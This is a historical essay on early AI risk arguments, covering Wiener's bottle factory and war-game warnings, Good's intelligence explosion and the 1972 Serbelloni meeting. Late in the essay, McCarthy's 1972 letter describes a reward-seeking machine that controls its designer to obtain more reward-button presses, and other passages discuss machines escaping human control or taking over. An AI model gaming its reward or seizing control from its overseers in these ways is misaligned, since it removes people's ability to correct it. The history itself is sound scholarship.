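# AI Risk Before Language Models: How Expectations About the Winning Approach Shaped the Debate

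## Ways of building AI and what a risk argument takes from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as reasoning, planning, recognizing objects and using language. Warnings that such machines might escape human control date from the 1950s, decades before the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents. Nobody had built the machines these warnings described, so the people giving them had to guess how advanced AI would work, and their guesses differed. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good imagined learning machines. Other writers imagined hand-written logic, programs that rewrite their own code, copies of human brains, or agents that learn to earn a reward.

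An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values that people intend. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) allows those values to be those of one person, an institution or all of humanity, so a system could be aligned with its owner and still do great harm to everybody else. Most people who argue that AI poses an existential risk expect alignment to fail in a machine so capable that nobody can undo the failure.

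### Five approaches

Among researchers, a paradigm is a broad approach to building AI, with its own methods and its own idea of where intelligence comes from. Five paradigms matter for the history of risk arguments.

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit facts, rules and search procedures that people write and can read. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, stated a strong version of the theory behind it in their 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that analysis would show anything with general intelligence, including humans, to be a symbol system.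 By "sufficient" they meant that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers began in 1972 to advise doctors on infections, shows the approach at work. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of its rules in both computer code and English, roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already settled. Typing HOW showed the basis for any of those conditions, which was sometimes just the doctor's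 own earlier answer. Experts could add or change a rule without reprogramming the rest. The program never reached hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the project, MYCIN's makers retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978 despite studies showing that its decisions were excellent.

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units whose behavior depends on the strengths of the connections. It gets its knowledge from a training procedure rather than from rules that people write down. The procedure compares the network's output on each example with the right answer, adjusts every connection strength slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection of examples many times. The standard example is AlexNet, from 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and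 Hinton 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes training it on 1.2 million photographs to pick the right one of 1,000 classes. It had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. On test photographs, its first choice was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, and the right class was missing from its top five 17 percent of the time, which was considerably better than any earlier system. Nobody can read one of AlexNet's numbers and disagree with it, as a doctor could with a MYCIN rule.

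Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to high totals become more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy (a rule that links situations to actions) with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a well-known case from the 2010s, the London company DeepMind trained a program to play Atari video games this way. The program received the screen image, chose joystick moves, and took changes in the game score as its reward. It reached human-level play on most of the games. The program used a neural network, but engineers can also apply reinforcement learning to other kinds of machine.

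Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of designing an intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner causes as well as the outward results that an ordinary simulation reproduces. If x(t) is the state of the brain at one moment and I is the input from outside, the model needs the same rule f that gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The project therefore requires a complete inventory of parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes, but not a theory of why brains are intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of its distance from success.

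Working examples of brain emulation are still tiny. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. The report's online edition covers a roundworm with about 300 neurons, a fruit fly with 140,000, a mouse with 70 million and a human with 86 billion. Even for the worm, the best simulation as of 2026 reproduces basic movements but cannot learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a skeptical assessment. Scientists have published full wiring maps for the fly. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strengths and delays, and that nobody has uploaded a fly.

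A large language model is a large neural network first trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and act. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described something close to a language model in the middle of the twentieth century, but language models before GPT-3 did poorly on any task outside their specific training. With GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, a user could put a description of the task or a few examples into the input. Burden lists addition, summaries, question answering, essays and conversation among the tasks GPT-3 could then do without any change to the network.

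### Which approach led when

- 1940s and 1950s: no approach had a clear lead. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts analyzed networks of idealized neurons in 1943, and Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a neural network machine in 1951. At the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which founded AI as a field, Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a hand-written reasoning program.
- 1960s to 1980s: symbolic AI led. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, recalled that symbolic programs improved so fast in the 1960s that they soon outclassed neural networks, which also needed more computation and memory than anybody then had. By the late 1980s AI, driven by expert systems (programs of MYCIN's type), was a billion-dollar industry.
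- 1990s to 2011: after a slump in funding and reputation, researchers concentrated on agents that perceive and act in some environment, and judged them by the quality of their decisions. Probability and statistical learning, as *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* recounts, tied the field more closely to statistics, control theory and neuroscience.
- 2012 to 2017: deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over after AlexNet. Reinforcement learning supplied many of the famous results, including the defeat of a world champion at the board game Go. The computation that went into leading systems had doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010. It then doubled every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that.
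- 2018 onward: language models moved to the front, on the basis of a network design from 2017 called the transformer.

Someone writing about AI risk in 1985 saw a different field of AI from someone writing in 2005, and neither had language models like today's to examine.

The approaches can be combined. Current models use both text pretraining and reinforcement learning. A developer first trains a network to predict text, then rewards it for answers that people prefer or for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. The result is at once a neural network, a language model and a reward-trained agent, and it can also write and run symbolic programs. Minsky had called for mixtures in 1990. He thought it was a mistake to ask which approach was best, because networks reasoned badly and symbolic systems handled analogy and exceptions badly. However, he imagined separate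 symbolic and neural parts under some kind of management, whereas a current model is a single network trained in successive stages.

### Three questions about the machine

Anyone who argues that AI endangers humanity has to establish or assume how fast the machine's ability will grow. Slow growth leaves time to notice a fault while the machine is still weak, but fast growth may leave only one attempt to get it right. They also have to explain where the machine's goals come from, since a very capable machine with harmless goals is not much of a threat. Finally, they need a reason to think people will fail to understand or correct the machine, because otherwise people could find the bad goal and remove it.

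None of these questions can be answered without some picture of the design. MYCIN improved when an expert added rules. A brain emulation would be of little use until the scan and the model both worked, but its owners could then make as many copies as their computers allowed. Designs differ just as much in where the AI's goals come from. A programmer may write them, a reward may shape them, or they may come from the person whose brain was scanned.

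Symbolic AI was the most reassuring approach for people who wanted to understand their systems. Newell and Simon told their audience that programs were not black boxes, and that running one a few times and looking inside would reveal a flaw. By 2013 the outlook was less hopeful. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, described a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent, while many of the field's most useful methods are among the least transparent. It classed neural networks and deep learning as non-transparent. Whether people can correct a system depends only partly on whether they understand it. Engineers can retrain a network that they do not understand, and one can imagine a machine whose plans are perfectly legible but which resists every attempt to change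 them.

The table gives the expectations in rough form. The early risk arguments did not account for language models, so the last row shows what people came to expect once these models existed.

| Approach | How fast would ability grow? | Where would goals come from? | Could people understand and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Step by step as people add knowledge; perhaps suddenly if a program could rewrite itself | Programmers write them in | Yes, by reading and editing the rules |
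| Neural networks | With more examples, larger networks and faster computers | Training examples and the measure of error shape them | Hard to understand; correction mostly through retraining |
| Reinforcement learning | With practice, which can be very fast in a simulated world | The reward shapes them | Behavior is visible, reasons are not; correction through a better reward |
| Whole brain emulation | Hardly at all until the scan and model work, then quickly through copying and faster hardware | The scanned person already has them | As well as people understand one another; the mechanism could stay obscure |
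| Language models | With more text, larger networks and more computation | Human writing, then further training | Instructions and answers in ordinary language; inner workings hard to read |

Some of these expectations look too neat even for their own time. MYCIN's rules were readable, but *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that they all had the same form, whether they stated a cause, a definition, a statistical correlation or a rule of thumb. A doctor could therefore see which rule the program had used without learning why it was true. The hope that an emulation would be as trustworthy as a familiar person is also in doubt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI, and points out that slightly wrong rules for learning could change the copy's personality over time.

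### Claims about any machine and claims about one design

Writers on AI risk present some claims as true of any sufficiently capable machine, whether it is built from hand-written rules, neural networks or brain scans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, and deliberately left open how anyone would build it. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

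Other claims depend on a particular design. Engineers could see why MYCIN reached a conclusion by reading its rules, which they cannot do with AlexNet. A brain emulation would plausibly start out with human motives, but that is no reason to expect them in a theorem prover. The worry that a machine will find an unintended way to raise its score applies only if the machine has a score. If a different design wins out, a claim of this kind loses its support. It may still be true of the winning design, but it needs a new argument.

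Claims are hard to sort into these two groups because a claim can be worded generally but rest on specific premises. Much of the writing on superintelligence treated the machine as an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that scores outcomes with a fixed function U and picks the action a with the highest average score, Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome). Burden grants that reinforcement learning comes close to this in one sense, since its agents learn to maximize expected reward. But humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose that way, so general intelligence cannot require it. Burden leaves open whether advanced AI will work like that. Instrumental convergence may therefore hold for every goal but apply only to machines that pursue a goal with some consistency.

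The idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, also depends only partly on how the AI is built. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would surpass them at that one too, whether it was an emulation or a symbolic program. But the length of each round depends on the design. A program that edits its own code might finish a round very quickly, while a large neural network may need a long new training run. For emulation, the delays are partly biological. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent help, the first human emulation would take roughly a year or more, because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature before each batch of experiments can begin.

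## Warnings about learning machines, 1951–1965

Alan Turing warned about intelligent machines in 1951, and he expected them to learn. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given to IBM researchers in December 1958, described an intelligence explosion several years before Good gave it that name. Most of the lecture concerns networks of artificial neurons. A year after that lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that programs that learn were starting to outplay their programmers, and that similar machines might soon help decide when to fire nuclear weapons. The first technical warnings therefore did not assume that AI would be made of hand-written logic, although Wiener's main example was closer to it than the word "learning" suggests.

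In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler had already predicted that machines would come to rule people. But he was extrapolating from steam engines and watches, and he didn't explain how a machine would think.

In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would keep records of what it had tried and how that had turned out, and its teacher would have two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain. If such machines were possible, Turing expected them to overtake "our feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage,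 but he said little more about it. His machines improve through teaching and conversation rather than by designing their own successors, and he did not discuss what goals they would have. He gave his listeners some reason to think that learning machines would become more capable than people, but hardly any to think that they would use that ability to do harm.

### Wiener and the checkers program

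Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his article, he disputed the popular reassurance that a machine must always stay under its maker's control because nothing can come out of it that people have not put in. His counterexample was a computer that played checkers.

In the simplest kind of game-playing program, the programmer picks features of a position, such as the number of pieces each side has and how freely they can move, and gives each a fixed weight. The program scores positions by the weighted sum of these features and chooses the move with the best score. Opponents find such a program rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best distinguished the wins from the losses and draws, and uses those weights from then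 on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program was markedly better than the man who had programmed it.

That man was Arthur Samuel of IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* gives the time as only 8 or 10 hours. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, and left it to find most of the weights. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, assuming its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it, and it could practice by playing both sides. Samuel knew about neural networks but chose not to use one, because the networks that anyone could then build were tiny compared with those of animals. He preferred a highly organized program that could learn only certain specific things. He could look up any of its weights at any time.

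Wiener nevertheless concluded that machines of this kind "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion is too quick, because Samuel could still switch off the computer that had beaten him at checkers. But he could no longer predict its moves or say what they were for, and the rest of Wiener's case builds on this narrower loss. Wiener argued that when designers program a machine to learn, they lose their working understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. He granted that people might in principle understand any machine they could build, but this could take years or even generations, and the machine might finish its task long before then.

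Speed therefore matters as much as obscurity, because an off switch is little help to someone who finds out too late that they need to press it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand up because they no longer sense the position of their muscles.

Wiener's last point was that a machine can be given the wrong aim. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory would be working as programmed, but the owner had asked for bottles when he wanted profit, and the machine ran too fast for him to notice the difference in time. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one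 they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it."

Norbert Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help program the launch of weapons in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too fast for the experience to stay relevant. It would have to practice on war games, as officers do, and somebody would have to define winning. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival.

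By 1964 Norbert Wiener was sure that people were considering the idea. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report the month before he died, he called it "top-level foolishness" to program war games by artificial criteria of success, since nobody was an expert in atomic war. He wanted computers to show what would happen if people pressed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to press it. He also said machines were certainly not learning more than people and would not for a long time, if ever. He thought the main danger was intellectual laziness, the wish to leave decisions to the machine.

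Wiener's argument therefore assumes less than Turing's. It requires only a machine that is faster than its operators at some task they have handed over, not one with more general intelligence than a person. In one passage Wiener went further. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave already has wishes of his own, and nothing about the checkers program suggests that it had any. The bottle factory is a better example because it is perfectly obedient.

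### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. In the main passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This was the usual view at the time. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) similarly told *Fortune* readers that people had to tell a computer both what to do and how to do it, in minute detail.

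Samuel's own program is hard to reconcile with the second half of that claim, because the point of the experiment was that he had not told it how to weigh most of the features. His claim was stronger regarding the program's aim, since he had fixed by hand the assumption that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. Samuel had explained that if somebody reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the object is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at that. He described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

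Wiener could have used the same example. If the programmer makes one mistake about the aim, every further hour of practice carries the program further from what he wanted. Samuel's reply refutes the idea of machines with a will of their own, but Wiener's factory does not have one. Wiener had been saying since the 1940s that machines would cause trouble by obeying. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a 1949 newspaper essay, unpublished at the time, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked rather than what they should have asked.

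Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he discussed a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952 and described Wiener's later concern as an almost paranoid obsession with dangers that had turned out "largely unjustified." On the record up to 1981 he had a point, since computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had bankrupted a country or started a war. But he also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel thought this was a mistake, and he mentioned that engineers would soon fit a million circuit elements on a square centimeter of chip. So by Samuel's own account, one of the reasons for Wiener's earlier calm no longer held.

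### Good's critical size

Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, saw two ways to build an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the physiology of the brain. The other was to analyze activities that require intelligence, such as chess or proving theorems, and write programs that carry them out. Most of the work so far had gone into writing programs. Imitating the brain was attractive because engineers might be able to copy its structure without understanding it. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, took the contrary view that a program can learn only the kind of thing that people could also tell it directly.

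The leading example of the brain-like approach was the perceptron, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A grid of sensors feeds a layer of units through random connections, and these units feed a few outputs. When the machine gives the right answer, the experimenter strengthens the units that contributed to it. Good was sympathetic to the idea but rather rude about the results. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and that nobody had properly reported the experiments, and he listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's main contributions. Good still saw merit in starting from random connections, because a large enough random network would contain every smaller network anyone might need, while a planned design could leave the right one out. He guessed that efficient machines would eventually combine the two approaches, using an ordinary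 computer for the parts of thinking that people had fully analyzed and partly random networks for the rest.

He estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988 counting from the lecture. The estimate was conditional on somebody building one within a century, which he considered more likely than not. He thought success was plausible because he expected electronic units perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and because engineers could choose among designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly. The sheer number of neurons, about five billion in the human cortex, counted against success.

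Good then wrote that once people had a capable enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology and nobody needed to work. The outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings," but did not explain how to do that.

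His last paragraph adds an argument about timing. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If usefulness rose steadily with size, people would live with weak artificial brains for years, find out what was wrong with them and adjust. But if a brain of half the critical size can do almost nothing, people never get that period of adjustment. Engineers build larger and larger networks that achieve little until one of them works, and that one can help to design its successors. The world then passes very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

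Good thought work on programs for ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain why it would lengthen the transition, but presumably a checkers player or a theorem prover is useful by itself, and each new program adds a little more. People would therefore meet partly intelligent machines earlier than they otherwise would, even if the best machines arrived no later. In Good's view, the choice of approach affected how much warning humanity would get, and this was part of why he recommended research on such programs.

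The phrase "critical size" recalls nuclear physics, and Turing had already used a nuclear comparison for minds in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A neutron that enters an atomic pile below the critical size sets off a reaction that dies away, while in a larger pile the reaction keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical. Arithmetic shows why such thresholds are sharp. If each idea leads to k others on average, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is 10 ideas when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, but it grows without limit when k is 1.01.

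Good's threshold, however, is the size at which a brain-like machine becomes useful, while Turing's is the point at which a process begins to drive its own growth. Good needed both thresholds to lie close together, because if a network becomes useful long before it can improve its own design, people get a warning after all.

He offered little evidence that the first threshold exists. Earlier in the lecture he had remarked that a chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a person. That fits a sharp rise in ability near human size, but a chimpanzee's brain is still useful. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, is more direct evidence against him. It was useful with a tiny fraction as many units as a human cortex has neurons, so his premise was false of the networks that engineers went on to build. The second threshold is still in dispute, and it became the subject of later models of takeoff,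 the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

### "The last invention"

Good returned to the subject in a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

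Good now favored one approach more openly. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry," with a very large number of parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. Its teachers would educate it much like a child, partly through reward and punishment, and it would have to be fluent in ordinary language. But he thought a more conventional computer was "just possible," because reliable electronic components might need far fewer operations than the brain uses. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

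Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This is surprising after the talk of extermination in 1958, and Good did not defend the claim at length. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". But he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. Because that enormous value could be negative, it does not obviously justify hurrying to build the machine.

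The lecture and the paper are compatible, since a society could start early and still have a long transition. But in the 1965 paper, Good thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If so, the transition would be short whatever the approach, though he gave no calculation to support the claim.

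Good had also pushed back his dates. In 1958 his central guess for a useful artificial brain was 1978. In the later paper he expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would be doing things that would attract large grants for further work, and he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. He continued to consider the danger. The abstract of Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, includes a proposal to found an association to deal with it.

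### Which steps need a learning machine

Good derived the core of the explosion argument from his definition alone, so it does not depend on learning or neural networks. The critical-size argument, by contrast, was about artificial brains from the start, and Good exempted programs on ordinary computers from it.

The steps in Wiener's argument divide less neatly into those that require learning and those that don't. A program can beat the person who wrote it without learning. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on fast search and on evaluation rules that people had worked out, and its programmers could not have played at that level. They also could not have followed its search as it ran, so fast search, like learning, can make a machine's reasons hard to follow. Learning adds the problem that a program can change after it has been inspected. A program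 that keeps adjusting its weights may play differently a month after an engineer tests it, whereas a fixed program will be the same. Samuel's program shows that this is a problem even when people can see every weight.

The danger from speed applies to any fast machine, whether or not it learns. Wiener thought that automata that did not learn were probably already used in push-button warfare. A warning system with ten fixed rules could launch missiles before an officer had checked the first radar report. Machines that do not learn can also obey instructions literally, and a few lines of ordinary code would be enough to bankrupt the bottle factory.

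Learning makes a badly chosen aim harder to avoid. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which has a preface from 1963, Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit. Good had given almost the same definition in 1958, saying that an organization with an aim learns if experience leads it to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. Both definitions take the criterion as given. The machine also has to apply the criterion over and over, which is easy in checkers, where games are short and the rules determine who has won. In war the real criterion can't be used for practice, so the designers have to invent a substitute, and all the machine's training goes into improving its performance on that substitute. Somebody who writes a war machine's rules by hand may have an equally poor idea of victory,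 but no training process searches through thousands of games for the places where that idea goes wrong.

Good and Wiener also drew opposite lessons from the same kind of program. Good cited checkers and chess programs as examples of the approach that would give people time to adapt, while Wiener based his warning on the best checkers program of the day. Good worried about machines arriving too suddenly, and Wiener about people handing over decisions too readily. A long transition with many useful programs would ease Good's worry, but it would also give people many more chances to put a machine with a badly chosen aim in charge of something important.

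## Why symbolic AI researchers thought the problem could wait

From June 11 to 15, 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Nine of them worked in AI or computing, at universities or companies such as IBM and Xerox. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland and came as a layman. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives and found that the group identified many dangers that people still worry about, but put off acting on them.

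Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh, organized the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation's support. He had been a close friend of Good's since their wartime codebreaking, and he gave the group Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, though not Wiener's article. Several of his guests had helped create symbolic AI. Alan Robinson had invented resolution, a method for proving theorems by computer. Cordell Green had worked out how a robot could plan by proving a theorem about its own actions, and Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT answered school algebra problems posed in English. The best known was John McCarthy, who wanted programs to reason from facts that people had stated in logic.

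Green outlined the topics. The group thought people might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because the systems were too complex for them to understand. Networks that ran cities might operate without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs" and let democracies tyrannize their citizens through better methods of detection, persuasion and coercion. The group also feared cut-throat competition between countries.

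Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, described how city residents might come to depend on computer systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Cities would first use ordinary programming to connect their systems for electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking and hospitals. Later they would probably add planning and decision-making abilities that researchers had developed for other purposes, such as space robots. None of these steps requires a machine as intelligent as a person.

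The group considered having auditors inspect programs, researchers write programs that understand other programs, and governments restrict access to large databases. But the conclusion the participants signed committed nobody to any of these remedies or to anything else. They recognized that computing and automation were having increasingly important social consequences, but said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

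### Faith and funding

Powell attributes the delay to the researchers' faith in their own work and to money. She sees that faith most clearly in McCarthy, who expected AI itself to help people choose good policies, and her example for money is Michie.

Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an independent opinion of AI. The council published his July 1972 survey the next year, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of the major impact researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion. If a program can take any of 10 actions at each step, each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 10. Ten steps give 10 billion sequences, and a computer ten times as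 fast can look only one step further. He was harshest about general-purpose robots, which were Michie's specialty. He also mocked "wild predictions", including one scientist's suggestion that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. After the report, British confidence in AI collapsed for almost a decade.

Powell's evidence for the influence of funding rests mostly on timing. In April 1971, Michie planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers, and his title referred to the "social responsibility" of the researcher. By June 1972, when he knew that Lighthill's report would probably cost him money, the title referred to "social implications" instead, and the agenda gave roughly equal space to benefits, such as computer aids for artists and composers.

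This plausibly explains why the benefits appeared, but it is a weaker explanation of why the group postponed action. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill, yet he was the participant most eager to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to arrange another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for more work. Most of them worked outside Britain, so Lighthill had no direct power over their funding, although Powell notes that governments in Britain and the United States were becoming less willing to pay for basic research. Lighthill may also have made the subject awkward, because anyone who warned of a machine takeover was implicitly predicting very capable machines, and Lighthill was already holding such predictions against the field.

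Powell goes further and calls the claim that 1972 was too early to speculate "disingenuous", because the men at Serbelloni speculated freely. But someone can list risks and honestly believe it is too early to make rules about them. Before the meeting, McCarthy had written down his reasons for believing this.

### McCarthy's letter

In a letter of April 21, 1972, McCarthy sent Michie eleven numbered points of speculation that he planned to argue at Serbelloni. Powell shows that McCarthy did attend, although a later history reported that he refused because it was too early to speculate.

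McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than humans in every way. But he believed this required some fundamental discoveries, and that researchers had most likely not yet identified the fundamental problems. Success might therefore take five years or five hundred. He did not expect people and robots to live together as equals, because a machine that matched a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer."

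McCarthy also thought machines were unlikely to develop humanlike goals of freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program the complexity of human motivation into them. He thought it would be easier and better to program them to tell people how to achieve goals within given constraints. People could devise safeguards to ensure they understood the consequences of taking a computer's advice, and he expected that with AI they would understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did in 1972. He considered the largest unknown to be what would happen to human motivation once people had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law.

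The next two points contain his only real warning. He wrote that a lot depended on whether people achieved AI by understanding intelligence and programming computers accordingly, which was the approach he advocated and thought most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself without humans understanding the improvements, which "may be dangerous" if people did it without precautions and understanding.

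McCarthy's example was a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button. The designer means to press it when the machine does something he likes, but the machine may find it easier to control him than to please him. It would seek control only as a means to more presses, even though nobody had programmed it with a humanlike desire for power, so McCarthy's earlier reassurance about goals does not cover this case. Turing had proposed in 1951 to teach a machine with similar keys. McCarthy set the case aside because he thought the existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous. Researchers on reward-trained agents later worked out his problem formally.

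He concluded that policy on AI at or above human level could wait until people knew more about it. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to produce it would know much more about the effects of each policy, and that one of the first questions to ask an intelligent system would be how people should use the system. He thought existing methods raised no special problems, since they were like any other advance in productivity and would matter less than computer terminals in the home. He rejected the idea that scientists should do without AI, as mountaineers do without helicopters, because humanity had too many urgent technological problems. He ended by doubting that the conference would be useful, saying "We may just waste each other's time."

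### Whether the safe approach would come first

The argument has four premises:

1. People will most likely reach human-level AI by understanding intelligence and writing programs based on that understanding.
2. Programs of this kind will be safe, because people will know what goals they have and what will follow from their advice.
3. Self-improving systems that nobody understands are still too primitive to do harm.
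4. By the time people can build an intelligent machine, they will know much more about how to use it, and they can also ask the machine.

If all four are true, it is reasonable to wait.

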